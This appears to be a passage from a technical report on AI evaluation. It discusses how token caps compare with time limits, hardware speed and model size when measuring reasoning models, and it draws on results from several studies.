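The clearest evidence on token budgets comes from an experiment in *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems. Two were rewarded for any correct answer, one with a training limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 16,000. The third was rewarded only if its answer was correct and its response stayed within a budget stated in the prompt.

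In the test, the prompt asked for an answer within 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and described how urgent the problem was. The researchers let every response run up to 32,768 tokens regardless of the budget, so they could measure both how often a model was right at any length and how often it was right within the budget.

| Reward during training | Correct at any length (1,000 requested) | Correct within 1,000 | Tokens used, 1,000 requested | Tokens used, 8,000 requested |
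|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.7% | 0.0% | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correct answer, 16,000 limit | 78.2% | 3.7% | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Correct answer, 8,000 limit | 78.6% | 28.4% | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Correct and within budget | 76.5% | 73.3% | 421 | 1,409 |

The last two versions were almost equally accurate when length didn't count. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, one scored 28.4% and the other 73.3%. An evaluator who saw only those two scores might conclude that the second model was far better at maths, when it had mainly learned to keep its answers within a budget.

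The original Qwen3-8B responded only slightly to the requested budget. When the budget fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, it used 16% fewer tokens, while the version trained on budgets used 70% fewer. Training with a shorter limit also shortened the model's responses at every budget, but the model adjusted much less to the number in the prompt.

Students also practise with timed papers, so a score that reflects practice isn't necessarily unfair. But most students who sit the AIME know what a three-hour exam is like, whereas only some models have learned to work within a token budget. When models are compared, that experience could affect their scores more than a difference in mathematical ability.

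### How well models judge their own time

A person pacing an exam also needs a rough idea of how long the next problem will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks, and then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their estimates had no clear relation to the real times.

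Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. Estimates made after the tasks were no better. GPT-4o's estimate was typically 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and when it worked with tools, its estimate was 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 10 minutes.

Models associate longer text with longer generation time. When Wang, Bai and colleagues showed models two responses and asked which had taken longer to write, QwQ-32B was right 91.5% of the time with no other clue. A model usually has no information about the speed of its hardware, so its errors in estimating seconds are partly unavoidable. These errors don't show that it would be equally bad at estimating tokens.

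GPT-5 and GPT-4o are also well behind current models. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, GPT-6 Astra could check the time and usually finished close to the requested duration. It paced itself much better than any model in Garikaparthi's results, although working for a requested period is a different task from solving a problem before a deadline.

### When an announced cap works like a timed test

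An announced token cap is a fair analogue of a time limit if the model is told the cap and the scoring rule before it starts, can track how many tokens it has left, and adjusts its work accordingly. For an exam with several questions, a single cap must also cover all of them together.

The bomb game meets most of these conditions, and an AIME exam could too if the software reported the remaining tokens after each question. A model trained to work within token budgets may not need such reports on single questions, as the third version in *Engagement Process* mostly didn't. Announcing the cap does little to make the test resemble a timed one for a model like Qwen3-14B, which wrote almost as much for a stated limit of 512 tokens as for one of 16,384.

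The evaluator can check this by running the same questions under the same cap with and without the announcement:

effect of the announcement = accuracy with the cap announced − accuracy with the cap hidden

Suppose a model scores 40% under a hidden cap of 8,000 tokens and 48% when the prompt states the cap. The model gained eight points by working differently. If it instead scores 40% both times and its responses are no shorter when the cap is stated, stating the cap probably made no difference, and the evaluator shouldn't describe the result as performance under time pressure.

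A third run should ask the model to be concise without giving a number. If that run also scores 48%, the model is responding to the request for brevity and not to the size of the limit. Two caps of very different sizes would also test this, because a model that paces itself should write noticeably less under the smaller one.

An unannounced cap is useful for measuring how much a model gets done in a given number of tokens at its usual pace. It's also better for comparing mathematical ability without giving an advantage to models that have practised with token budgets, although it still favours models that write briefly. To make a claim about how a model copes with a deadline, the evaluator has to tell the model that it has one.

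## What the cap says about hardware speed

Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and an evaluator runs the model on three services that differ only in speed.

| Speed of the service | Time to write the response | Result under a 25,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 400 seconds | Finished |
| 100 tokens a second | 200 seconds | Finished |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 20 seconds | Finished |

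The model gets the same mark on all three services. Under a cap of 15,000 tokens, it would fail on all three. So the cap removes serving speed from the score, which is why Wen and colleagues counted tokens in their games. But someone who needs the answer within a minute can use only the third service, and they can't learn that from the capped score.

### Converting tokens into seconds

For a response that uses no tools, a reasonable approximation is:

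response time = waiting and reading time + tokens generated × seconds per token

The first term is the time before the first token appears. If that is 2 seconds and the service then generates 100 tokens a second, a 20,000-token response takes 202 seconds.

The same formula turns a deadline into a token cap:

tokens that fit = (deadline − waiting and reading time) ÷ seconds per token

With a 60-second deadline and a 2-second wait, the caps for the three services are 2,900, 5,800 and 58,000 tokens. An evaluator who applies these caps to saved responses may get three different accuracies for one model, each an estimate of how often that service would deliver a right answer in time. Speeds vary, so figures from a slow day are safer. If the middle service drops to 60 tokens a second and the wait grows to 5 seconds, its cap falls to 3,300 tokens.

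Wen and colleagues checked how well tokens predict time on DeepSeek's own service. Over whole games, running time rose by 0.0473 seconds per token, or about 21 tokens a second, and a straight line accounted for 99.86% of the variation. The line included a constant of about 335 seconds, so it doesn't apply directly to a single response. The researchers then reran the games in real time, with the world advancing every six minutes instead of every 8,000 tokens or so. An agent that combined a slow planner with a quick decision-maker still beat either one alone in all three games.

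That is good evidence that results under token limits can also hold under time limits when the token rate is known and steady, though it comes from one provider and one model family. If DeepSeek doubled its speed, 8,000 tokens would take about three minutes, but scores measured in tokens would stay the same.

Tools add a third term to the formula, the time the model spends waiting for them. Ma and colleagues varied this time in four text games. When the tools responded immediately, a smaller, faster model could win under the same time limit because it made more moves. When each call took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in every game. A cap on output tokens doesn't include this waiting time.

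### Waiting and reading

Before a model generates any output, the request has to cross the network, reach a suitable machine and perhaps wait in a queue. The model then processes the prompt, which is much faster per token than generating output because the model can handle many prompt tokens in parallel.

The research group Epoch AI measured the time to the first token for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked each model to reply with the word "OK", so that for long prompts most of the time would be spent processing the prompt. The table shows how much time another 10,000 prompt tokens would add, according to curves Epoch AI fitted to the results.

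| Model | Added milliseconds at 100,000 tokens | Added milliseconds at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71 | 216 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 136 | 324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 129 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 218 | 218 |

The two GPT models take longer to process each extra stretch of text than the one before, while Sonnet's added time is constant. Opus's added time also looks constant, but its timings were too noisy to be sure. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 both take a little over a second to start replying to a 50,000-token prompt. At 850,000 tokens, Sol takes about 18 seconds and Sonnet about 11.5.

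Epoch AI attributes the difference to how the models process long text. In full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. Claude models seem to rely less on full attention. This is an inference from timings, but it is plausible because several open models have reduced their use of full attention to limit that work.

This matters little for the AIME, where reading a 500-token question would add about a hundredth of a second or less at these rates, compared with minutes of writing. Reading time matters more for agents, which may send a long history with every call. If the provider had to process the whole history each time, twenty calls with 500,000 input tokens each would take about 140 seconds of waiting and reading with Sonnet 5 and 180 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Providers avoid much of this delay by reusing work from earlier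 calls, but the saving varies and doesn't change the output token count.

A new version of a model can also change the conversion between tokens and time. GPT-6.1 Sol takes about a second longer than GPT-6 Sol to start on a 50,000-token prompt, but about two seconds less to start on an 850,000-token prompt.

### What sets the writing speed

A chip has to read a model's weights from memory for every pass that produces a token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory, therefore often limits how fast the model generates text. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 GB. The 40 GB version of Nvidia's A100 chip can read about 1,555 GB a second, so each pass takes at least 9 milliseconds and one user gets at most about 110 tokens a second. A larger model usually generates text more slowly on the same chip, and a chip with faster memory raises the maximum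 speed.

Several other things move the speed up or down:

- **Other users.** The chip can use one reading of the weights to produce a token for each of many requests. Grouping requests this way greatly increases the total output, but a large group can slow each user down.
- **The text so far.** The chip also has to read stored results for earlier tokens, and with full attention these keep accumulating. The 20,000th token may therefore take longer than the 1,000th, and the formula's single figure for seconds per token is an average.
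- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping them up to the first it rejects. If it accepts three and adds one of its own, a single pass yields four tokens. This works best on predictable text, so the same service can write routine code faster than an unusual proof.
- **Quantization.** Storing the weights with fewer bits leaves less to read, but may change the model's answers.

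A token cap doesn't fully remove the effect of hardware on the score, because of quantization. Two hosts may run the same open model at different precisions, so its accuracy under the cap could differ between them. The three services in the opening example get the same score only because they run exactly the same model, including its precision.

Evaluators can look up typical speeds, but they have to check what the figure includes. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, tests services every six hours, sending several requests at once. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, since November 2026 it has calculated output speed by dividing the number of tokens by the full duration of the request, including the initial wait. Adding the wait again in the formula would count it twice.

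This definition also makes short responses look slower. If a service takes 5 seconds to start and then writes 100 tokens a second, its speed under the new definition is 67 tokens a second for a 1,000-token response and 98 for a 20,000-token one. Older figures from Artificial Analysis aren't directly comparable, because the company used to count every model's output with one common tokenizer and now uses each provider's own count.

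### Slow per token, quick to finish

Running every model on the same chip removes the differences between services, but tokens per second is still not a good guide to how long a task takes. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models (LLMs)*, ran five open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on one A100. In three tasks based on 660 multiple-choice questions, the models had to choose an option, paraphrase the question, or answer with an explanation.

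When the models only had to choose an option, Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B took the longest per token but were among the fastest to finish, because they added the least text to the single letter the prompt asked for. When the models explained their answers, Llama-2-7B generated tokens quickly but was among the slowest to finish, while Gemma finished first because it wrote far less. The paraphrases were closer in length, so speed per token was a better guide to total time.

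These models are old and don't produce long hidden reasoning, so their particular order no longer matters. The arithmetic behind it is still relevant, because a model that takes twice as long per token but needs a third as many tokens finishes in two-thirds of the time. Conde and colleagues compared times and lengths, not accuracy, so their results don't show which model would give the most correct answers by a deadline.

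### Scoring the same answers by the clock

Zhou and colleagues scored answers by time in AlphaDiana, which compares models working alone with the same models inside three harnesses. They used 6,848 attempts by each of these four systems, originally run with a limit of 9,300 seconds (just over two and a half hours). They applied 17 lower limits to the saved records, marking a correct answer as wrong if it came after the limit. Lower token caps can be applied after a pilot by the same method.

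In 35 of 36 combinations of model, test and system, at least one of the lower limits kept 99% or more of the original accuracy, so nearly all of them needed less than the full limit. The order of the systems also stayed the same across limits this generous, wherever the researchers could compare at least two systems. This is some support for the original rankings, but these limits barely reduced any system's accuracy, and a tight deadline could still change the order.

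The models took an average of 683 seconds alone and 577 in the OpenClaw harness, but the slowest tenth of attempts took at least 1,124 seconds alone and 1,635 in OpenClaw. All four figures are averages over nine pairs of models and tests. The models would probably miss a 20-minute deadline more often in OpenClaw despite the lower average, so an evaluator interested in deadlines needs the spread of times as well as the mean. Zhou and colleagues didn't fully match the load and settings of the services across runs, so another laboratory could get different times from the same systems.

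### Realtime-Bench and its three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate thinking from serving speed. It has 50 tasks in which the screen keeps changing, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one, the model has to win a live auction without bidding above $3,600. In another, it steers a snake to eat five apples. The model receives a screenshot for each second of the task and replies with one action, such as a click or a key press.

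The researchers ran the tasks with three clocks:

- **Wall clock:** the task keeps moving during the actual wait for the model's reply.
- **Paused clock:** the task stops while the model thinks, then moves on by one second.
- **Token clock:** the task moves on by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, hidden reasoning included.

With the token clock, an action that takes 640 tokens takes effect 10 seconds after the screenshot it responds to, however fast the service is. The model misses the screenshots in between. The prompt includes the rate, 64 tokens per second, and a note that it doesn't limit the length of a response. Each task has a time limit, however, so a five-minute task allows at most 19,200 tokens in total.

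The table gives the success rates of two models at high and low effort.

| Model and effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |

The drop from the paused clock to the token clock shows how much a model loses when it has to think at a standard speed. At high effort, the drop was 40 points for Claude and 36 for Gemini, so both models lost most of their successes to time even when their real speed played no part. High effort helped both models when the clock was paused, but they did better at low effort on the token clock. Kimi-K3 still benefited from more thinking on the token clock, rising from 24% at low effort to 36% at high effort.

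The difference between the token-clock and wall-clock results reflects how the real service's speed compared with the standard speed. The difference was 16 points for Claude and 10 for Gemini at high effort. With 50 tasks, 10 points is five tasks, so some of it may be chance. The wall-clock figures are from the first of three runs, but the averages over all three were close to them, at 12.7% for Claude and 24.7% for Gemini.

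A failed game of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, suggests that slow token generation wasn't Gemini's main problem. On the wall clock, Gemini used 1,501 tokens and took 12.52 seconds on a move with a 10-second limit. That is about 120 tokens a second, nearly twice the token clock's rate. The same move would have taken 23 seconds on the token clock. Gemini still did worse on the wall clock overall, most likely because every real request also includes network delay, queueing and the reading of a new screenshot, which the token clock doesn't count. Those delays can matter more than generation speed when a model makes many short decisions.

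The token clock also leaves out speed advantages that a user would notice. At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for quick responses, ranked third of six models on the wall clock but fifth on the token clock. Tang and colleagues consider the token clock a more direct comparison of how well models decide under time constraints. It probably is, but someone choosing a voice assistant has good reason to prefer the wall-clock ranking. Speed isn't enough by itself, though. At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2 averaged 2.2 seconds per decision and succeeded on about 9% of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.0 seconds and succeeded on about 43%.

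### The token rate is an assumption

Tang and colleagues chose 64 tokens a second because it roughly matches real writing speeds, and because in a pilot it left room for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning between screenshots. These reasons are sensible, but they would also support a somewhat different rate. The researchers tested three rates at low effort, and also the paused clock.

| Model | 32 tokens a second | 64 | 128 | Paused |
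|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |

At 64 tokens a second, Kimi-K3 is 20 points behind Claude and 30 behind Gemini. At 128, it is level with Gemini and two points ahead of Claude. The small reversals, such as Gemini's 56% and 54%, are probably noise, but Kimi-K3's 34-point jump is a difference of 17 tasks. Kimi-K3 would look poor at acting in time if it were tested only at 64 tokens a second, and among the best if tested only at 128.

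The time a token cap allows depends on how fast the model generates tokens. A cap of 36,000 tokens is a fair substitute for a 12-minute limit at 50 tokens a second, but at 1,000 tokens a second the model reaches it in 36 seconds. An evaluator can set a cap without assuming a speed, but should state the assumed speed when describing the cap as a time limit.

### Ten attempts at once

The conversion from tokens to time also fails if the evaluator uses the wrong token count. A model generates the tokens in a single response one after another, but separate attempts at the same problem can run in parallel. At 100 tokens a second for each attempt, ten attempts of 20,000 tokens would take 2,000 seconds in sequence and little more than 200 seconds in parallel, although the total is 200,000 tokens in both cases.

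*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports two token counts. Total tokens are all the tokens the model generates across its attempts. Sequential tokens are those it must generate one after another, so when attempts run in parallel, the sequential count is the length of the longest attempt. If every token takes the same time, the sequential count determines the shortest possible wait.

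The table shows this calculation for ten attempts that average 12,000 tokens. The longest attempt uses 20,000 tokens, and the third to finish uses 8,000.

| Method | Total tokens | Sequential tokens | Time at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average attempt | 12,000 | 12,000 | 120 s |
| Ten in turn | 120,000 | 120,000 | 1,200 s |
| Ten at once, waiting for all | 120,000 | 20,000 | 200 s |
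| Ten at once, stopping when three finish | Up to 80,000 | 8,000 | 80 s |

The last method, which Agarwal and colleagues call first finish search, takes the most common answer among the attempts that finish first. In this example it is faster than a single average attempt, although it uses more than six times as many tokens. Its accuracy depends on the model. On the harder problems in their tests, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its shorter attempts and 48% of its longer ones. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 22% and 45%, so stopping early would tend to keep its worse attempts.

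These times assume that the service can process ten requests at once. A chip serving few users can process them alongside its other requests with little slowdown, but on a busy service, or under a strict usage limit, some would have to wait.

An evaluator who runs parallel attempts has to decide whether to cap sequential tokens or total tokens. A cap of 20,000 sequential tokens works like a deadline. Each attempt can use up to 20,000 tokens, so ten attempts can use up to 200,000 in total. A cap of 20,000 total tokens works more like a limit on total computation, and leaves each of the ten attempts only 2,000 tokens if divided equally.

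Usage reports usually give only the total number of tokens. An evaluator can estimate the wait from that total for a single response, but not for a system that runs several hidden agents in parallel. If four agents each write 5,000 tokens at the same time, the report shows 20,000, and an evaluator who assumed 100 tokens a second would estimate a wait of 200 seconds instead of about 50. The evaluator has to time such a system's responses directly.

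## What the cap says about model size

A cap of 4,000 tokens lets a large model do far more computation than a small one. To produce a token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. For a whole response:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

A model's active parameters are those it uses for each token. A dense model uses all of its parameters every time. If two dense models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both write 4,000 tokens, the smaller does about 64 trillion operations and the larger about 560 trillion, or 8.75 times as many. An evaluator would have to let the smaller model write 35,000 tokens to give them equal computation.

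For a single model, the choice between counting tokens and counting operations hardly matters. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) points out that switching only rescales the graph. When models of different sizes are compared, the switch can change which one ranks higher.

Limits in seconds or dollars give different allowances again. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) cites 2024 speeds and prices for two sizes of Llama 3. The fastest service using Nvidia chips generated about 400 tokens a second with the 8-billion-parameter model, at 20 cents per million tokens, and about 150 a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, at 90 cents per million. The table shows how many tokens the smaller model would get if the larger one got 4,000.

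| What the evaluator holds equal | Tokens for the 70-billion model | Tokens for the 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Seconds | 4,000 | about 10,700 |
| Price | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Computation | 4,000 | 35,000 |

The models differ less in speed than in size because a provider can split a large model across several chips, which read its weights in parallel. On a single chip, time per token follows size more closely. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) ran small reasoning models on a Jetson Orin, a chip for robots and other devices. A model with 14 billion parameters was 9.3 times as large as one with 1.5 billion and took 7.8 times as long per token (about 0.187 seconds, compared with 0.024).

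### Active parameters and unpublished sizes

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, so total size is a poor guide to the computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It does less arithmetic per token than a dense 8-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights, but needs nearly four times as much memory to store them.

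Closed models can't be placed on this scale because their developers don't publish either number. *LARK* (2026) tested models on writing programs for graphics chips and proving them correct. It could plot results against active parameters for only three of its smaller models, and not for GPT-6 Luna, whose size is unpublished. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (16 billion active parameters) proved 25% of its programs correct, GLM 5.3 Flash (18 billion) 54% and GLM 5.3 (40 billion) 79%. The difference of two billion parameters is unlikely to explain why GLM 5.3 Flash proved twice as many programs as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which comes from a different developer.

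Price can't substitute for the missing model sizes. In the same test, GLM 5.3 used less than a third as many input tokens per proof as DeepSeek, but cost $73 per proof compared with DeepSeek's $39, because DeepSeek's tokens were much cheaper. Every model's output was only 0.7% to 2.4% of its input, so a cap on output alone would not have counted most of the tokens processed.

### Thirty models and "Time's Up!"

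Sun, Wang and colleagues ran an early test of how model size affects accuracy under a token cap. They tested 30 open models, mostly from 2024, on GSM8K and MATH-500. These included ordinary chat models, models specialised in maths, and reasoning models.

When a model had 25 tokens of its budget left, the software added "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:" and let the model finish. The prompt instructed the model to stop reasoning and answer when it saw this signal, but didn't specify when the signal would come. Sun and colleagues also tried hard cuts, but based their comparisons of model size on these forced answers.

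The table shows how the ordinary Qwen2.5 models did on GSM8K. One prompt asked them to reason step by step, and another asked for a quick answer followed by a check. The budget of 175 tokens includes the 25 reserved for the answer. (An earlier version of the paper labels the same scores as a budget of 150.)

| Parameters | Step by step, 175 tokens | Quick answer first, 175 tokens | Step by step, up to 4,096 tokens |
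|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 43.4% | 73.9% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 35.0% | 85.7% |
| 7 billion | 48.1% | 78.2% | 91.9% |
| 14 billion | 39.0% | 82.8% | 94.8% |
| 32 billion | 56.3% | 88.8% | 95.9% |
| 72 billion | 57.8% | 85.6% | 95.8% |

With the step-by-step prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion model from the same family by 9 points and stayed ahead at budgets from 100 to 400 tokens. With the quick-answer prompt, the 14-billion model was ahead at 175 tokens and the two were level at 75. Which of the 1.5-billion and 3-billion models scored higher also depended on the prompt. Size still helped overall, since the two largest models had the highest scores with both prompts.

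Sun and colleagues attribute the 7-billion model's lead to its shorter answers. When both models had room to finish, its step-by-step answers averaged 14.2% shorter than the 14-billion model's. Both were usually right when they finished but made mistakes when the software forced them to answer early, so the limit hurt the model with longer answers more. This explanation is plausible and fits the quick-answer results, because running out of time does less harm to a model that has already written an answer. The researchers could have tested it more directly by setting each model's budget as a percentage of its average answer length without a cap.

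The same study found that another 7-billion-parameter model, Phi-3-small, matched or beat the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium on MATH-500 at budgets below 400 tokens. The cap probably isn't the cause, because the smaller model also scored slightly higher with up to 4,096 tokens, at 50.8% against 49.6%. Phi-3's developers say they trained both models on the same data, with slightly more passes over it for the larger one. The larger model may have gained little from its extra parameters.

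### When the budget is in seconds

The advice on model size changed when Sun and colleagues converted tokens into time. They measured how long each model took per token on one Nvidia A800 chip, then compared five Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, at equal times. Under tight time limits, the 7-billion model was clearly the best on both maths sets, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models overtook it as the limits loosened. At equal tokens, the 32-billion model was well ahead of the 7-billion one even at 175 tokens.

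If time per token were proportional to size, the 7-billion-parameter model could write about 800 tokens in the time the 32-billion-parameter model took to write 175. That would be enough to finish most GSM8K problems, since the Qwen models' accuracy levelled off at a little over 400 tokens. The smaller model would probably score close to its 91.9%, while the larger one scored 56.3% at 175 tokens.

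Sun and colleagues recommend models of around 7 billion parameters for devices that must answer quickly. They warn that the best size may depend on how each developer trained its models, which outsiders usually can't see. They also warn that their conversion doesn't cover differences in hardware. Splitting the larger model across several chips, for example, would narrow its disadvantage. The 7 billion figure is too old to guide a choice among current reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens on a problem.

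### Same size, different scores

Under a token cap, scores can differ more between models of the same size than between models of very different sizes, as the study's results for four 32-billion-parameter models on MATH-500 show. The middle column gives scores with the quick-answer prompt, and the last gives scores with the step-by-step prompt and a much larger budget of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 8,192 for the three reasoning models.

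| Model | 225 tokens | 4,096 or 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 53.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47.4% | 86.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.6% | 87.6% |

At a limit of 225 tokens, the four models' scores spanned almost 18 points. Among the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised the score at that limit by only 8 points, from 50.0% to 58.0%. The three reasoning models scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B when the limit allowed long reasoning, and lower when it didn't.

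Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues found a more extreme case on simple tasks such as sorting, adding and averaging lists of numbers (*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, 2025). They compared Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, with two versions of the same size that Microsoft trained to reason at length.

| Model | Average tokens | Accuracy | Accuracy with a 1,024-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
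| Phi-4 | 379 | 78.92% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 6,066 | 72.23% | 53.48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 6,781 | 69.54% | 44.33% |

Phi-4-reasoning was 6.7 points behind Phi-4 when it had plenty of tokens, and it lost another 18.75 points under the cap. It used an average of 1,013.5 tokens under the cap, so nearly all its responses must have reached or come close to the limit. Asking it to be concise shortened its responses by 63%, but they were still 5.9 times as long as Phi-4's, and its accuracy fell. An evaluator who knew only the sizes of these models would expect them to score similarly under the cap.

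Srivastava and colleagues attribute the wasted tokens to training on long reasoning, and the Phi-4 comparison supports this. Their Qwen results are more mixed. Qwen3-14B wrote 3,608 tokens on average and scored 86.52%, while the older Qwen2.5-14B wrote 260 and scored 63.74%, though the two models differ in more than reasoning length. Long reasoning therefore doesn't always go with lower accuracy, even on basic arithmetic, but it does make a model more likely to hit a tight cap.

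Training can also make a model both more accurate and more concise. Across four sets of competition maths problems, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that Qwen-4B scored 65.7% with an average of 6,155 tokens, while Qwen-4B-Instruct, which is the same size, scored 71.8% with 3,573. A smaller model, Qwen-0.6B, averaged 8,723 tokens and scored 43.8%. But the smaller Qwen2.5 model wrote less than the larger one on GSM8K, so size alone doesn't predict which models a cap will cut off first. The reversals that Guedes de Souza and Panisson found among four models could reflect training as much as size.

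### What a model can do between tokens

A given model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, but the amount of useful work can vary a great deal. One model may write out both sides of a comparison before giving the result, while another writes only the result. The second uses fewer tokens, even if both did the same calculations.

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tested this unwritten reasoning. In one item, the model should respond in a foreign language if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The prompt then sets an unrelated task. The correct choice is always the foreign language, and the model has to make it with its first word, so it can't write out the sums. They gave 4,000 such items, covering eight kinds of reasoning, to 18 models. They left out reasoning models, which could have worked out the right language before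 answering.

GPT-4.5 did best, at about 75%. Several smaller models scored below 40%, including Claude 3.5 Haiku at 34.3%. But Llama 3.1 405B scored 65.6% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the larger model does nearly six times as much arithmetic per token. Evidently, more computation per token doesn't guarantee that a model can do more reasoning in each token.

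Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that active parameters matter more than total size. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, scored no higher than the older-style dense Llama with 70 billion parameters. This is weak support, since Maverick practically matched that model's score, with 64.9%, using about a quarter of the active parameters. Llama 4 Scout also has 17 billion active parameters but scored only 11.5%. The researchers expect a link between size and unwritten reasoning, but say they can't establish one while so many developers keep their models' sizes secret.

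The test may also be easier for models that readily switch languages, and some models may have relied on shortcuts in the wording. It still shows why a token does not represent the same amount of reasoning in every model. A cap of 1,000 tokens is less restrictive for a model that can reliably skip steps than for one that has to write them all down.

On a set of puzzles, *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Kimi K2 used the most tokens, while GPT-5 was the most accurate at every difficulty and used its tokens most efficiently. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, so outsiders can't tell whether it also used less computation or did more computation per token.

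### A test that would isolate size

To measure the effect of size, an evaluator needs several models that differ in size and as little else as possible. They should come from one family, share a tokenizer and training data, and be trained to reason by the same method. A shared tokenizer removes one source of unequal allowances. The training method matters because the Phi-4 versions differ so much even though they are the same size.

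The evaluator can then run every model on the same questions with a generous cap, save the responses and score them under three sets of limits. The table gives an example for dense models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. It assumes speeds of 200, 120 and 60 tokens a second on the chosen hardware and ignores the short wait before the first token.

| Parameters | Equal tokens | Equal seconds | Equal computation |
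|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 8,000 | about 26,700 | 128,000 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 32 billion | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

If the 32-billion-parameter model scores higher at equal tokens but the 8-billion-parameter one scores higher at equal computation, the larger model uses tokens more efficiently and the smaller one uses computation more efficiently. If the larger model scores higher under all three sets of limits, its lead doesn't depend on which resource the evaluator counts. Repeating the comparison at several budgets would show whether the result changes as the limits tighten.

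The evaluator should also record how many tokens each model actually uses. An 8-billion-parameter model with a cap of 32,000 tokens may stop after 6,000, and so do less computation than the 32-billion-parameter model at 8,000. *Inference for Reasoning Models* likewise recommends measuring cost from the tokens used and the time taken, not from the cap.

### Studies that come close

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 under a range of caps. When the budget counted only arithmetic, each size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When it also counted reading from memory, the 14-billion model beat the 4-billion and 8-billion ones even at budgets where accuracy was below 40%.

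The difference comes from attention, which the simple formula at the start leaves out. The computation for attention grows with the square of the response's length. Attention also reads stored results, which are large even in small models. For 32,000 tokens, they take up 3.5 gigabytes in Qwen3-0.6B and 8 in Qwen3-32B, although the larger model has more than 50 times as many parameters. Long responses therefore take a lot of computation and memory relative to a small model's size.

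When Sadhukhan and colleagues count only arithmetic, 8,000 tokens from the 14-billion-parameter model equal about 24,000 from the 4-billion-parameter one (the simple formula would give 28,000). Under their fuller measure, the same 8,000 tokens equal only about 9,000. An evaluator who used the simple formula could give the smaller model about three times as many tokens as it should get.

These costs were calculated for a service that handles many requests at once on Nvidia's B200 chips. On a local machine with one user, reading the weights can account for most of the cost, and the researchers say smaller models may then be the better choice. This setup is closer to the conditions in which Sun and colleagues favoured a 7-billion-parameter model.

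The Qwen3 family is also an imperfect test of size, because its developers directly trained the 32-billion-parameter model to reason but taught the smaller dense models largely from bigger models' outputs. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that above 14 billion parameters, longer reasoning was a better use of resources than a bigger model. When they repeated the analysis on DeepSeek's distilled models, this threshold fell to 7 billion.

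Some of the Srivastava results happen to come close to an equal-token comparison. On the basic maths tasks, the six dense Qwen3 models all averaged between 2,846 and 3,608 tokens. Accuracy rose from 50.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 81.9% with 4 billion, but only to 86.5% with 14 billion. It then fell to 84.1% with 32 billion, a drop small enough to be noise. The 32-billion model did about seven times as much parameter arithmetic per problem as the 4-billion one and scored 2.2 points higher. The benefit might well be larger on harder problems.

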